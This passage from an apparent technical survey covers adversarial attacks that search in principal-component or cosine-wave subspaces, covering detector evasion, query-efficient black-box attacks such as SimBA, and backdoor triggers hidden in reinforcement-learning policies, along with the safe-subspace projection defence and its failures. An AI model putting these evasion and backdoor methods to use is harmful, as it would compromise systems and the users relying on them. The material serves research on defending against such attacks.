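A likely reason is that the components stay the same from step to step. An attacker who draws new random groups at each step measures the gradient along up to 3,840 directions in ten steps, more than the image has pixel values. With principal components, the attacker measures the same 400 directions ten times and never learns about the rest of the gradient. If so, the result reflects the use of a fixed basis as much as the use of PCA, and an attacker could avoid the problem by adding a few new random directions at each step.

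Bhagoji and colleagues also attacked Clarifai, a commercial image-moderation service. They used random groups because they had no knowledge of Clarifai's training set, and an attacker cannot build a useful PCA basis without representative images. The attack succeeded on 20 of 21 images (95.2%), with around 200 queries each.

### The two ends of the spectrum

The leading components describe common differences between clean images, such as a brighter background or a large object in a different place. A perturbation built from them therefore resembles ordinary variation. The last components describe combinations of pixel changes that rarely occur among clean images.

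The eigenvalues measure how unusual a perturbation is. Moving an image a distance $c$ along $u_i$ shifts it by $c/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ standard deviations of the clean images. If the standard deviation is 10 along an early component and 0.01 along a late one, a move of length 1 is 0.1 standard deviations along the early component and 100 along the late one. The two perturbations have the same $\ell_2$ length, but a detector that uses the statistics of clean images can easily detect the second.

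Attackers may still find the late components useful, because training does little to control how a network responds to changes along them. In a fully connected first layer, every training update to a unit's weights is a weighted sum of input images. If no training image has any content along a direction, the updates never change the weights along it, and those weights keep their random starting values unless the training procedure shrinks all weights. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters everywhere, so filters learned from the middle of the image also respond to changes at an edge that was blank in every training image.

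### The dispute over detecting adversarial images

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, reported that adversarial images have abnormal weight on the late components, and built a detector from this. The detector whitens an image by computing its coefficient along every component and dividing each coefficient by the standard deviation of the training images along that component. It then computes the variance of the image's late coefficients and flags the image as adversarial if that variance is high. The late coefficients start at the 700th for MNIST, the 2,500th for CIFAR-10 and the 10,000th for Tiny-ImageNet.

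The AUROC measures detection as the probability that the detector gives an adversarial image a higher score than a clean one, and guessing gives 50%. Against the fast gradient sign method, the detector's AUROC was 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Against an attack with many small steps, it was 100% on MNIST, 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and 92.4% on Tiny-ImageNet.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their own detector. They added a penalty that kept the variance of the late coefficients within one standard deviation of its average for clean images. The attack then produced no adversarial MNIST digits and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images. They still warned that future attacks might bypass the detector completely.

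Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, repeated the comparison with an attack that looks for the nearest adversarial image in $\ell_2$ distance. They found the same difference on MNIST and traced it to the dataset, whose digits sit in the middle of the picture. The pixels near the border are therefore almost always black, and the last components consist mostly of those pixels. The last 74 of the 784 components account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance. Ordinary attacks brighten border pixels slightly, which gives the late components coefficients that clean digits never have.

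This also explains the most extreme number in Hendrycks and Gimpel's original paper, where every fast-gradient MNIST image had a coefficient variance more than 10 billion standard deviations above the clean average. The range they used contains 85 components, including all 74 of the nearly constant ones. Whitening divides the coefficients of those 74 by standard deviations close to zero, so almost any change to the border would produce an enormous score.

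On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images. This is hard to reconcile with the 92.8% that Hendrycks and Gimpel measured, but Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack that makes smaller changes. They also compared the average size of each coefficient across many images, whereas the original detector uses the whitened variance within one image. The simplest explanation is that only some attacks on CIFAR-10 disturb the late components, in which case large coefficients on those components would be a property of the attack and not of adversarial images in general.

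Their second argument matters more for subspace attacks. Carlini and Wagner generated adversarial images that differ from the originals only in the first $k$ components, and the detector missed them. This is a subspace attack with a PCA basis. The detector's score depends only on late coefficients, so if $k$ is small enough to exclude them, an altered image gets exactly the same score as the clean one. Hendrycks and Gimpel had tried to achieve this with a penalty, which discourages changes in the late components but still allows them, whereas restricting the basis removes those directions from the search.

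The idea that adversarial changes lie in the late components persisted after this exchange. *Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020) cites earlier evidence for it and builds a detector on CIFAR-10 that randomly changes an image's late coefficients to test whether the image is close to a decision boundary. This test could work even if the idea is wrong, because it only requires adversarial images to lie closer to a boundary than clean ones.

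### Projection onto leading components as a defence

If adversarial changes did depend on the late components, discarding those components could protect a classifier. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) proposed this defence in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*. They project the training images onto the leading components, train a new classifier on the result, and apply the same projection to every image the classifier later receives. They tested the defence on MNIST and on a dataset of human activities, using neural networks and support vector machines. They report that attackers who knew about the defence had to make changes up to five times as large, and that accuracy on clean data usually fell by 0.5–2%, but they do not claim that the defence is a complete solution.

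Carlini and Wagner retested the defence on MNIST. They trained 26 fully connected networks on between 9 and 784 components and measured how much a white-box attacker had to change an image to get a chosen wrong answer. The network with 25 components was the hardest to attack, nearly three times as robust as the one with all 784. It was still less robust than almost any undefended convolutional network, and such a network was also more accurate, at 99.5%.

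The defended networks also had a weaker architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of PCA. Carlini and Wagner therefore tried a version that projects the image onto the leading components and then reconstructs it, so that a convolutional network can use it. With the architecture held fixed, the projection gave no extra robustness. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) repeated the conclusion that PCA projection fails against white-box attacks, and added that a large reduction in dimension can destroy details that classifiers need.

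The projection gives so little protection against a PCA attacker because a network that receives only $B^\top x$ has a gradient that is always a linear combination of the columns of $B$. An attacker who confines the search to the same basis therefore captures the whole gradient, so the captured gradient share is $\rho = 1$. An ordinary network can also respond to the later components, so the same basis may capture much less of its gradient.

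### Variance is not sensitivity

The main objection to a PCA basis is that it ranks patterns by how much they vary in the images, whereas an attacker needs patterns that change the victim's output. A hypothetical game illustrates the difference.

Suppose a Pong-like game has the usual 64 × 64 image with three colour channels. The upper half holds 32 decorative panels of 8 × 8 pixels, which brighten and fade independently. In the lower half, a white ball of 2 × 2 pixels moves over a black court and visits every position equally often. The example omits the paddles to simplify the arithmetic.

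Each panel covers 192 pixel values. If they rise and fall together with a standard deviation of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, the panel contributes a variance of $192 \times 0.2^2 \approx 7.7$ along a single direction. The ball lights only 12 values at a time. Its total variance is about 12, but because the ball can be almost anywhere, this is spread over roughly 2,000 directions, none with a variance above about 0.02.

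With $r = 32$, the principal components are therefore the 32 panels, or mixtures of them, and they account for about 95% of the variance in the images. If a policy's output depends on the ball and not on the panels, its gradient has no component in the span of these 32 patterns, so $\rho$ is zero and the attack fails at any budget. A random basis of 32 patterns would do slightly better than PCA, capturing 0.26% of the gradient on average.

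Rescaling every pixel value to the same variance before the PCA does not make the attack work. Each panel pattern then has a variance of 192, because its pixel values still vary together, while no ball pattern has a variance above about 12. Removing the panels helps only a little. The 32 leading components would then describe the ball's movements, but they would capture at most about 6% of its variance, because a few fixed patterns cannot represent a small object that appears in thousands of places. Using the late components does not work either, because there are thousands of them and the eigenvalues do not show which ones matter.

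A real policy may react to decoration that has no bearing on the game, and a PCA basis would then capture some of what the policy reacts to. In other tasks, large changes in the image also matter for the decision. For example, when a car drifts towards the edge of the road, much of the camera image shifts and the correct steering changes too.

The classifier experiments show, also with real images, that variance along a direction does not guarantee that a network is sensitive to it. Bhagoji and colleagues used a simple baseline attack that perturbed each image along the difference between the average images of two classes, a direction in which the data clearly vary. On their main MNIST network, this attack fooled the classifier on 44.8% of images, compared with 8.5% for random noise. On CIFAR-10, noise was more effective, with an error rate of 19.4% compared with 9.3% for the difference of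 averages. The CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 7.6% of images even without a perturbation.

How well a PCA basis works depends on the victim's training as well as on the images. Bhagoji and colleagues ran the one-step attack on a second CIFAR-10 network with the same architecture, trained on adversarial images made with an iterative attack. The attack succeeded on 47.5% of images with 400 principal components, the same rate as with all 3,072 pixel values, and on 38.4% with random groups. On the ordinary network, principal components had done no better than random groups. Adversarial training seems to have moved this network's sensitivity towards the leading components, so a PCA basis that works poorly against one policy could work well against another that plays the same game.

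## Principal components in attacks on reinforcement-learning agents

PCA of an agent's observations has its clearest role in research on backdoor attacks. The attacker trains a policy to act harmfully when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the observation, and to play well otherwise. A user who downloads the policy and tests it sees only the good play.

A test-time attacker has to find patterns that the victim already responds to, whereas a backdoor attacker can choose a pattern and then train the victim to respond to it. Directions in which clean observations hardly vary are attractive for a backdoor trigger, because ordinary play will not set it off by accident and the hidden response need not disturb normal behaviour.

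### The safe subspace

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence based on principal components. It is designed for a user who lacks the resources to retrain a suspicious policy but can run it for a while in an environment without triggers. The user collects observations there and, as in PCA, computes the eigenvectors $u_1, \ldots, u_D$ of their covariance matrix, with variances $\lambda_1 \ge \cdots \ge \lambda_D$. The first $d$ eigenvectors span the safe subspace, $E$. The others span its complement, $E^\perp$, where clean observations have little or no variance.

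During deployment the attacker adds a trigger $\delta_t$ to the observation $o_t$, and may choose it in the light of everything the agent has observed so far. The defence projects each observation onto $E$ before the policy receives it. If $P = \sum_{i \le d} u_i u_i^\top$ is the projection and the observations are centred, then

$$P(o_t + \delta_t) = Po_t + P\delta_t = Po_t .$$

The last step holds only if the trigger lies entirely in $E^\perp$, which Bharti and colleagues assume. They also assume that the distribution of clean observations has no heavy tails, that clean observations have only a bounded component in $E^\perp$, and that altered observations have an average length of at most $b$. Finally, the policy must be smooth, meaning that moving an observation by a distance $x$ changes the action probabilities by at most $Lx$ in total.

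In the worked example, the agent should go left, which earns no immediate reward but yields a return of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ from later rewards. A trigger in one observation makes it go right instead, where it collects a reward of 1 and then nothing more. With $\gamma = 0.99$, altering this one observation cuts the episode's return from 99 to 1.

### What the guarantee requires

Bharti and colleagues compare $V^*$, the best expected discounted return without any attack, with $V_{\text{def}}$, the return of the defended policy under attack. With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that

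$$V^* - V_{\text{def}} \;\le\; \frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i>d}\lambda_i} \;+\; e$$

with probability at least $1-p$, provided that the number of clean observations satisfies

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{c_0\, d\, b^2 L^2 K^4 \lambda_1^2}{(\lambda_d - \lambda_{d+1})^2 (1-\gamma)^4 e^2}\left(D + \log\frac{2}{p}\right).$$

Here $c_0$ is a fixed constant and $K$ measures how heavy the tails of the observations are.

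The first term accounts for the reward lost by projecting clean observations. The projection discards a component whose mean squared length is $\sum_{i>d}\lambda_i$, and the smoothness assumption limits how much this can change the policy's actions. A wrong action can reduce later reward by up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and such errors accumulate over the episode, which gives the second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. This term remains however many observations the user collects, unless clean observations have no variance in $E^\perp$.

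The second term, $e$, covers the error in estimating $E$. It shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, but slowly if $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_{d+1}$ are close, because directions just inside $E$ are then hard to tell from directions just outside it in a small sample. The trigger adds nothing to the bound, since the exact projection removes it.

For images, the required sample is far too large to be practical. The Breakout agent that Bharti and colleagues defended receives four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, so $D = 28{,}224$, and they chose $d$ near 20,000, which makes $dD$ about 560 million. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest possible return is 100. Requiring $e$ to be at most a tenth of that brings the product of the dimension, discount and error factors to about $5.6 \times 10^{14}$, before the remaining factors are included. In their abstract, Bharti and colleagues give the order of the sample size as $D/((1-\gamma)^4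 e^2)$, which omits $d$, a factor of thousands when the safe subspace contains most of the pixel dimensions.

### Boxing and Breakout

In practice the defence needed far fewer observations than the theorem requires. Bharti and colleagues trained backdoored policies for two Atari games by rewarding harmful behaviour when the trigger was present.

The Boxing agent receives 32 bytes of the console's memory instead of images, with eight bytes from each of the last four time steps. The trigger sets one unused byte to its maximum value. That byte is always zero in clean play, so the trigger lies exactly in $E^\perp$. When the trigger appears, the agent walks up to its opponent and takes punches without fighting back.

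In Breakout, the trigger is a 6 × 6 pixel square near the top left of the playing area. It makes the paddle stay still, so the agent quickly loses its lives. With enough clean observations, the defended policy recovered its clean score in both games while the trigger was active. Each score is the average of four trials of five episodes.

The user has to choose $d$. Bharti and colleagues kept every eigenvector with a variance of at least $10^{-10}$, which gave 24 dimensions in Boxing and about 20,000 in Breakout, just before a sharp drop in the spectrum. Scores fell when they kept too few dimensions, because the policy lost details it needed, and when they kept too many, because part of the trigger came through.

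The threshold is so low that "low variance" means almost no variance, and the safe subspace for images is much larger than a PCA search space with a few dozen patterns. The low threshold also explains why Breakout needs tens of thousands of observations, because 2,048 observations cannot span a subspace of 20,000 dimensions, whatever the theorem's constants are. Bharti and colleagues drew each observation from a separate episode, but found that about twice as many correlated observations worked equally well.

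### Triggers that resemble ordinary play

If part of the trigger lies inside $E$, the projection leaves that part unchanged. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) tests this on Breakout, with one missing tile in the wall as the trigger. Tiles routinely disappear in Breakout, but the game's rules make this particular gap practically impossible.

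The defence failed. Vyas and colleagues increased the number of clean observations, but the agent's score under attack did not improve. They also tried safe subspaces of up to 28,000 dimensions and found only a slight improvement above 25,000. The projected image still showed the gap in the wall, although the same procedure had erased a white square.

The safe subspace $E$ can contain pictures that never occur in clean frames. Suppose tile A always disappears before tile B. Clean frames then show both tiles, only B, or neither, but never A alone. The centred frames still vary in two independent directions, one for each tile, so $E$ contains every combination of the two, including A alone. PCA does not exclude combinations that never occur, so an attacker who wants a rare trigger does not need the low-variance directions.

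The result also limits the theorem's guarantee, because the theorem's central assumption restricts the attacker, not the user. Bharti and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of the defence. In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) also point out that the defence deals only with patterns added to the observation, whereas in multiplayer games an opponent's moves can also serve as the trigger. The agent sees those moves as ordinary changes in the picture, so a projection would probably preserve them.

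Vyas and colleagues also object that the procedure is slow. It took several days to run on Breakout, longer than it took to train the agent. The computation grows with $D^3$ for finding the eigenvectors and with $D^2$ for projecting each observation. On Breakout, the projection takes about 800 million multiplications per time step.

Another proposed defence monitors the policy's internal activations. In a grid world where an agent has to cross lava, a detector that counted unusually high or low activations caught 92% of episodes with a trigger and raised false alarms in 3% of those without one. The detector was not tested on Breakout, so the two defences have no common benchmark.

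### How much of the trigger must lie outside

The missing tile and the white square are close to the two extremes. In *ORAN-DEFEND*, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) measured cases in between, but on radio data instead of images. Their agents control cellular networks and receive eight measurements, such as bit rate, error rate and signal strength, at each of 20 time steps. The safe subspace keeps 20 of the resulting 160 dimensions.

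Uddin and colleagues adapted four backdoor attacks. TrojDRL alters observations and rewards throughout a training episode, BadRL alters them only at the most sensitive steps, SleeperNets reshapes rewards after the episode, and Q-Incept inserts fabricated experience into the agent's memory. All four use triggers that make the connection look worse than it is.

In the main test, Uddin and colleagues projected each trigger onto $E^\perp$ before using it. The defence then recovered all of the lost return for all four attacks, as the algebra predicts. A second test used the triggers without that projection:

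| Backdoor attack | Trigger length outside $E$ | Squared length outside $E$ | Lost return recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 97% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 45% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 20% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 13% | 0.0% |

Uddin and colleagues call the first of these percentages an energy fraction, but their formula divides lengths, not squared lengths. Only the squared version in the table is comparable to the captured gradient share $\rho$.

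Recovery is greater when more of the trigger lies outside $E$, and Uddin and colleagues conclude that this is the only predictor of recovery. Four attacks are too few to support that conclusion, particularly as they also differ in how they train the policy. The SleeperNets figure is also uncertain, because another comparison of the same defence gives 7.5%. The table does show that removing nearly half of a trigger's squared length can leave most of the damage in place.

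The main test is also easier than playing Breakout. The agent has only two actions, and the same one is right at every step. A defence could erase nearly all the information in the observation and still succeed if the policy then defaults to the right action. This may be why recovery stayed at 100% when Uddin and colleagues estimated the subspace from only eight observations, which span at most seven directions after centring. In Breakout, the projected image has to show where the ball is.

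An attacker who can tamper with the supposedly clean observations can also change which directions fall in $E$. When triggers contaminated 10% of the sample, recovery from the unprojected BadRL trigger fell from 99.9% to zero. Uddin and colleagues explain that the contamination gave the trigger's directions enough variance to be included in the safe subspace. For Q-Incept, however, contamination raised recovery from zero to 33%.

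A nonlinear defence worked much better against the unprojected triggers. Uddin and colleagues used only clean data to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an observation and then reconstructs it. Replacing each observation with its reconstruction recovered between 94.7% and 100% of the lost return. An autoencoder can learn which combinations of values occur, as well as which values vary, so it may also help against triggers like the missing tile. None of these experiments tested it on an agent that plays from images.

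### Attackers who work in the complement

*Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Gao, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reuses the split between $E$ and $E^\perp$ in an attack on several agents that train separately and then average their policies. A complete backdoor in one shared policy might attract attention, so the attack divides the eigenvectors of $E^\perp$ into groups and assigns one to each malicious agent, which trains a backdoor whose trigger uses only that group. Averaging the policies should then assemble the full backdoor in the honest agents.

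Gao and colleagues prove that the averaged response to the separate triggers differs from the response to the full trigger by at most $2Lb$, where $L$ and $b$ are the smoothness and length limits from the safe-subspace model. This is a weak guarantee. Two sets of action probabilities can never differ by more than 2 in total, so the bound is informative only if $Lb$ is below 1. It would also hold for any triggers within the length limit, whether or not they came from the same backdoor.

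In Breakout and the submarine game Seaquest, the cooperative backdoor lowered scores by about as much as TrojDRL did. These experiments do not test the geometry, because Gao and colleagues give no dimension for the safe subspace and describe the Breakout trigger as a sequence of actions, not as a pattern built from eigenvectors. If an attacker did build the triggers from eigenvectors, dividing them among several agents would not protect them from the projection defence, because every piece would still lie in $E^\perp$.

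*Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents another attack, SpecDRL. It places triggers in what the abstract calls the "least sensitive subspaces" of the agent's observations, poisons only the most influential time steps, and adjusts the rewards so that the agent's value estimates stay consistent. The abstract reports that the attack succeeds nearly 100% of the time across 12 Atari environments and preserves normal play.

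The abstract does not define "least sensitive", which has at least two plausible readings. It could refer to directions in which clean observations vary little, as in the safe-subspace model, in which case projection onto $E$ would remove the triggers. It could also refer to directions in which the network's output barely changes before the poisoning. Clean observations can vary a lot in those directions, so the projection could leave a trigger intact, as it would with one made from the decorative panels in the earlier hypothetical game. The attack's success rate does not show which reading is right, so SpecDRL is not yet evidence for or against PCA as a way of choosing triggers.

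### Test-time attacks in a PCA basis

All of these attacks alter the policy during training. None of the experiments optimises test-time perturbations within the principal components of an ordinary image-based policy's observations, so they do not measure how much reward the agent would lose to such an attack. The missing-tile backdoor shows that a policy can learn to respond strongly to a pattern inside $E$, but a policy without a backdoor might ignore the same pattern.

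Xiang and colleagues (2018) also combined PCA with reinforcement learning, in a model that predicts which adversarial examples will mislead a Q-learning pathfinding agent but does not construct them. It does not supply image-sized patterns for an attacker to combine, so it does not define a search space.

The safe-subspace defence would do little to stop a test-time PCA attack, because a perturbation built from the first 32 components passes through unchanged whenever $d$ is at least 32. It would also leave most random noise in place in Breakout, where the projection retains 20,000 of 28,224 dimensions and so preserves on average 71% of the noise's squared length, or about 84% of its length.

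The missing experiment could reuse the design of CIVA's ablation. It would replace the critic's 32 patterns with the 32 leading principal components of frames from many episodes, keep the agent, the pixel budget and the number of gradient steps the same, and compare the loss in reward with the loss from 32 random patterns. Recording $\rho$ at each frame would show whether any difference came from better alignment with the victim's gradient or from the smoothness of the patterns.

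## Search spaces built from cosine waves

A cosine basis depends only on the image's size, so it needs no sample images and no access to the victim. Studies of image classifiers provide most of the evidence on whether it captures more of a victim's gradient than a random basis does.

### The transform and its low-frequency block

The two-dimensional DCT turns a colour channel $X$ of $d \times d$ pixels into $d^2$ coefficients, each giving the strength of one wave pattern:

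$$V_{j_1 j_2} = N_{j_1} N_{j_2} \sum_{a=0}^{d-1} \sum_{b=0}^{d-1} X_{ab} \cos\!\left[\frac{\pi}{d}\left(a+\tfrac12\right) j_1\right] \cos\!\left[\frac{\pi}{d}\left(b+\tfrac12\right) j_2\right] .$$

The frequencies $j_1$ and $j_2$ run from 0 to $d-1$ and count the half-waves from top to bottom and from left to right, respectively. The scaling factors are $N_0 = \sqrt{1/d}$ and $N_j = \sqrt{2/d}$ for every other $j$. $V_{00}$ is therefore proportional to the channel's average brightness, and the coefficients of the low-frequency waves are in the top-left corner of $V$. For a colour image, the attacker transforms each channel separately.

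The transform preserves $\ell_2$ length because the scaled waves are orthonormal. The pixel-by-pixel products of two cosines of different frequencies add up to zero. For a cosine multiplied by itself, the sum is $d/2$, or $d$ for the constant cosine, and the factors $N_j$ scale both sums to 1. With two pixels, for example, the transform takes $(3, 1)$ to $(4/\sqrt2,\, 2/\sqrt2)$, and the squares add up to 10 in both cases.

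To build a low-frequency perturbation, the attacker:

1. chooses $k \times k$ weights for each channel and puts them in the top-left corner of an empty coefficient matrix;
2. leaves all the other coefficients at zero;
3. applies the inverse DCT to get the change to the pixels.

At a ratio $k/d$ of 1/8, the search space for a 64 × 64 × 3 image has $8 \times 8 \times 3 = 192$ dimensions, or 1.6% of the image's total. Its highest-frequency wave repeats about every 18 pixels, so the light and dark stripes are each about 9 pixels wide. To get close to the 32 dimensions that CIVA uses, an attacker could keep 3 × 3 coefficients per channel. This gives 27 patterns, none with more than one full cycle across the image in either direction.

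A white-box attacker gets the projected gradient $B^\top g$ by applying the DCT to the pixel gradient and discarding everything outside the block, so $B$ doesn't need to be stored. This saves memory on large photographs, since at a ratio of 1/8 the matrix for a 224 × 224 colour image would have about 354 million entries.

### How densely adversarial images fill the block

Guo and colleagues chose low frequencies because most of the recognisable content of a photograph lies there, which is also why JPEG compression works. They reasoned that a network trained on photographs should respond strongly to low-frequency waves.

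They tested this on ResNet-50, a standard classifier, using 1,000 ImageNet images. For each ratio, they added random perturbations of a fixed length from the low-frequency block and counted how often the classifier's answer became wrong. The success rate was highest at a ratio of about 1/8, which keeps 2,352 of the 150,528 dimensions, and lowest when the perturbations could use all frequencies.

This experiment tests the break-even condition almost directly. A random perturbation of length $c$ inside an $r$-dimensional search space typically changes the stand-in by about $c\,\|g\|_2\sqrt{\rho/r}$, compared with $c\,\|g\|_2\sqrt{1/D}$ in the full space. If smooth noise does more harm than full-space noise of the same length, it is probably because $\rho$ exceeds $r/D$.

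Guo and colleagues then ran a white-box attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and confined it to the block:

| Ratio | Dimensions | Success rate | Mean squared change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all frequencies) | 150,528 | 100% | $2.8 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | $6.9 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | $16.1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | $15.6 \times 10^{-5}$ |

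At a ratio of 1/8 the attack still always succeeds, but the squared change is 2.5 times as large. If the classifier were linear around each image, the squared change would grow by a factor of $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the share of the squared gradient that the block captures, so $\rho$ would be about 40%. A random basis of the same size captures 1.6%. The 40% estimate is rough because networks are not linear and the table averages over many images, but an error of a few percentage points would not change the comparison.

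### Queries saved in two black-box attacks

The boundary attack needs only the classifier's final label. It starts from a noisy image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it towards the original. In each round the attacker adds random pixel noise, pulls the image slightly closer to the original, and keeps the result only if the classifier is still wrong. Guo and colleagues replaced the pixel noise with noise from the low-frequency block. The median number of queries needed to reach a mean squared change of 0.001 fell from 4,020 to 1,128.

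Part of this saving comes from using fewer queries per round, not from the cosine waves. The original attack uses two queries per round, whereas the low-frequency version fixes the size of the noise step and needs only one. Counted in rounds, the medians are about 2,010 and 1,128, a factor of 1.8 instead of 3.6. The low-frequency version also chose its ratio for each image by running several ratios in parallel and repeatedly dropping the less successful half.

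The other attack, natural evolution strategies (NES), estimates the gradient from the scores of many randomly altered images. In this test, where the attacker sought a particular wrong answer, a ratio of 1/2 reduced the median from 22,389 queries to 12,444, again a factor of 1.8, and raised the success rate from 94.7% to 98.6%. The block keeps a quarter of the dimensions at this ratio, so each probe could be at most four times as informative, even if the gradient lay entirely inside the block.

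The low-frequency attack also worked when the classifier first compressed its input as a JPEG or reduced its colour depth to three bits. It brought the average squared change down to about 0.001 after 30,000 queries, without knowing which processing the classifier used. The ordinary boundary attack, which searches over pixels, made no progress in either case.

### SimBA and SimBA-DCT

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduces SimBA, an attack that does not estimate the gradient. It needs only the classifier's probability for the correct class and an orthonormal set of patterns. The attacker picks an unused pattern $q$ at random, adds $\eta q$ to the image, and keeps the change if the probability falls. Otherwise the attacker tries subtracting $\eta q$, and discards the pattern if that does not lower the probability either. This takes about 1.4 to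 1.5 queries per pattern.

Since the patterns are perpendicular and the attacker never reuses one, $n$ accepted steps give a perturbation of length exactly $\eta\sqrt{n}$. With the step size $\eta = 0.2$ used in the experiments, 100 accepted steps produce a length of 2. Doubling the step size lets the attacker reach the same length in a quarter as many accepted steps.

In the basic version of SimBA, each pattern changes one colour value of one pixel. SimBA-DCT uses cosine waves instead, starting with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adding another thirty-second whenever it has tried them all. On one ImageNet image, 98% of the sampled low-frequency waves lowered the correct class's probability when either added or subtracted, compared with 73% of the single-pixel changes. The waves also lowered it more steeply.

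On 1,000 ImageNet images, again with ResNet-50, the results were:

| | SimBA (pixels) | SimBA-DCT |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer: median queries | 944 | 582 |
| Any wrong answer: mean queries | 1,665 | 1,283 |
| Any wrong answer: success rate | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Chosen wrong answer: median queries | 7,038 | 4,854 |
| Chosen wrong answer: mean queries | 7,899 | 8,824 |
| Chosen wrong answer: success rate | 100% | 96.5% |

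The low-frequency version is faster than the pixel version on a typical image but worse on a few difficult ones, so its median query count for reaching a chosen answer is lower but its mean is higher. Guo, Gardner and colleagues report that it failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, although the success rate in their table implies 3.5%. The pixel version succeeded on every image.

The order of the search probably explains these failures. SimBA-DCT starts with the slowest waves and stops after 30,000 patterns, so it never reaches the fastest ones. A search over random single-pixel changes covers every frequency from the start. An attacker could therefore guard against failure by mixing a few pixel changes or fast waves into the search, but the experiments did not include this.

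On CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 × 32 pixels, using cosine waves instead of pixels brought no gain. Both versions always produced the chosen wrong answer, with a median of 297 queries for pixels and 312 for waves.

Guo, Gardner and colleagues suggest that the same procedure could work against policy networks, but they did not test it. At 582 queries per frame, an episode of 1,000 frames would take 582,000 queries, far more than a single photograph. The attacker would also have to finish each frame's search before the agent acts.

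### Low frequencies or just fewer dimensions

Restricting a search to low-frequency waves both reduces the number of dimensions and selects particular frequencies. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, separated these effects by comparing four masks of equal size. One keeps the lowest frequencies, one the middle, one the highest and one a random selection. On ImageNet images of 299 × 299 pixels, a typical mask kept 128 × 128 coefficients per channel, about 18% of the total.

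They used a gradient attack with momentum and perturbations of up to 16/255, or 32/255 when aiming for a chosen wrong class. The victims were NasNet, a classifier without defences, and a network trained on adversarial images. They tested the second network alone and behind each of four preprocessors from the best defences in a 2017 competition: a trained denoiser, random resizing and padding, a set of geometric transformations, and a median filter.

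In the direct attacks on NasNet and the adversarially trained network, and in the attacks on the preprocessors, the low-frequency mask always beat the other three. The reduction in dimensions alone therefore does not explain its success. Whether it also beat an attack with no mask depended on the victim:

| Victim and attack | Low-frequency mask compared with no mask |
|---|---|
| Undefended, white-box | Worse |
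| Adversarially trained, white-box, 1 step | Better |
| Adversarially trained, white-box, 10 steps | About the same or slightly worse |
| Adversarially trained, white-box, 10 steps, chosen answer | Better |
| The same network behind a preprocessor | Much better |
| Transfer from other models to an undefended one | No better |
| Transfer from other models to defended ones | Much better |
| Transfer to defended ones, chosen answer | Both largely fail |

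In the preprocessor tests, the attacker computed the perturbations on the adversarially trained network without its preprocessor. The denoiser, which won the competition, gave no protection against low-frequency perturbations. In general, these perturbations fooled the defended models about as easily as the undefended one.

The query savings on ResNet-50, which also had no defence, are consistent with this result because Guo and colleagues' attackers had to discover the gradient through queries, while Sharma and colleagues computed it. An attacker who already has the gradient of an undefended classifier weakens the attack by discarding the gradient's high-frequency waves, and saves no queries. The low-frequency block helps an attacker who lacks the gradient, or one whose victim has learned to resist or filter out high-frequency waves.

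Low-frequency changes are also easier to see. At 16/255, Sharma and colleagues found that unrestricted perturbations were invisible, but perturbations confined to 128 × 128 coefficients or fewer were visible, although the pictures remained recognisable. A per-pixel budget counts a smooth patch and fine noise of the same height as equal, but people notice the smooth patch more easily. CIVA's budget is larger, at 24/255, so a low-frequency attack at that budget would probably be visible to a person watching the game.

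### Vulnerable frequencies depend on the dataset

Sharma and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier that misclassified 12.9% of clean images. The white-box attack succeeded on 54.6% of images when it could use all 32 × 32 frequencies, 46.4% when restricted to 16 × 16, and 26.5% when restricted to 4 × 4. They attribute the difference from ImageNet to image size, because small images lack a wide range of frequencies to choose from.

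Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that the images' content matters more. They applied the DCT to the gradients of several classifiers and averaged the results over each validation set. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the gradient was strongest at high frequencies, and adversarial training moved it towards low ones. For ImageNet and its smaller relative TinyImageNet, the gradient was already strongest at low to middle frequencies before adversarial training. The pattern remained when they shrank the ImageNet pictures and retrained, so size alone cannot explain it. It also appeared with a different network architecture.

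Attacks limited to one frequency at a time showed the same pattern as the gradients. High frequencies damaged the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier most, and low frequencies damaged the adversarially trained one most. A DCT attacker who always keeps the top-left block, which holds the low frequencies, would therefore mostly miss the frequencies that do the most damage to the ordinary classifier.

However, "low" frequency means different things in these experiments. Maiya and colleagues number the 64 frequencies of the standard 8 × 8 DCT block, whose slowest non-constant wave repeats every 16 pixels. The fastest wave in Guo and colleagues' block at a ratio of 1/8 repeats about every 17 pixels. Nearly everything in that block would therefore fall at the very bottom of the 64-step scale, and a classifier sensitive to "low to middle" frequencies on that scale may also respond to many waves that the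 block leaves out.

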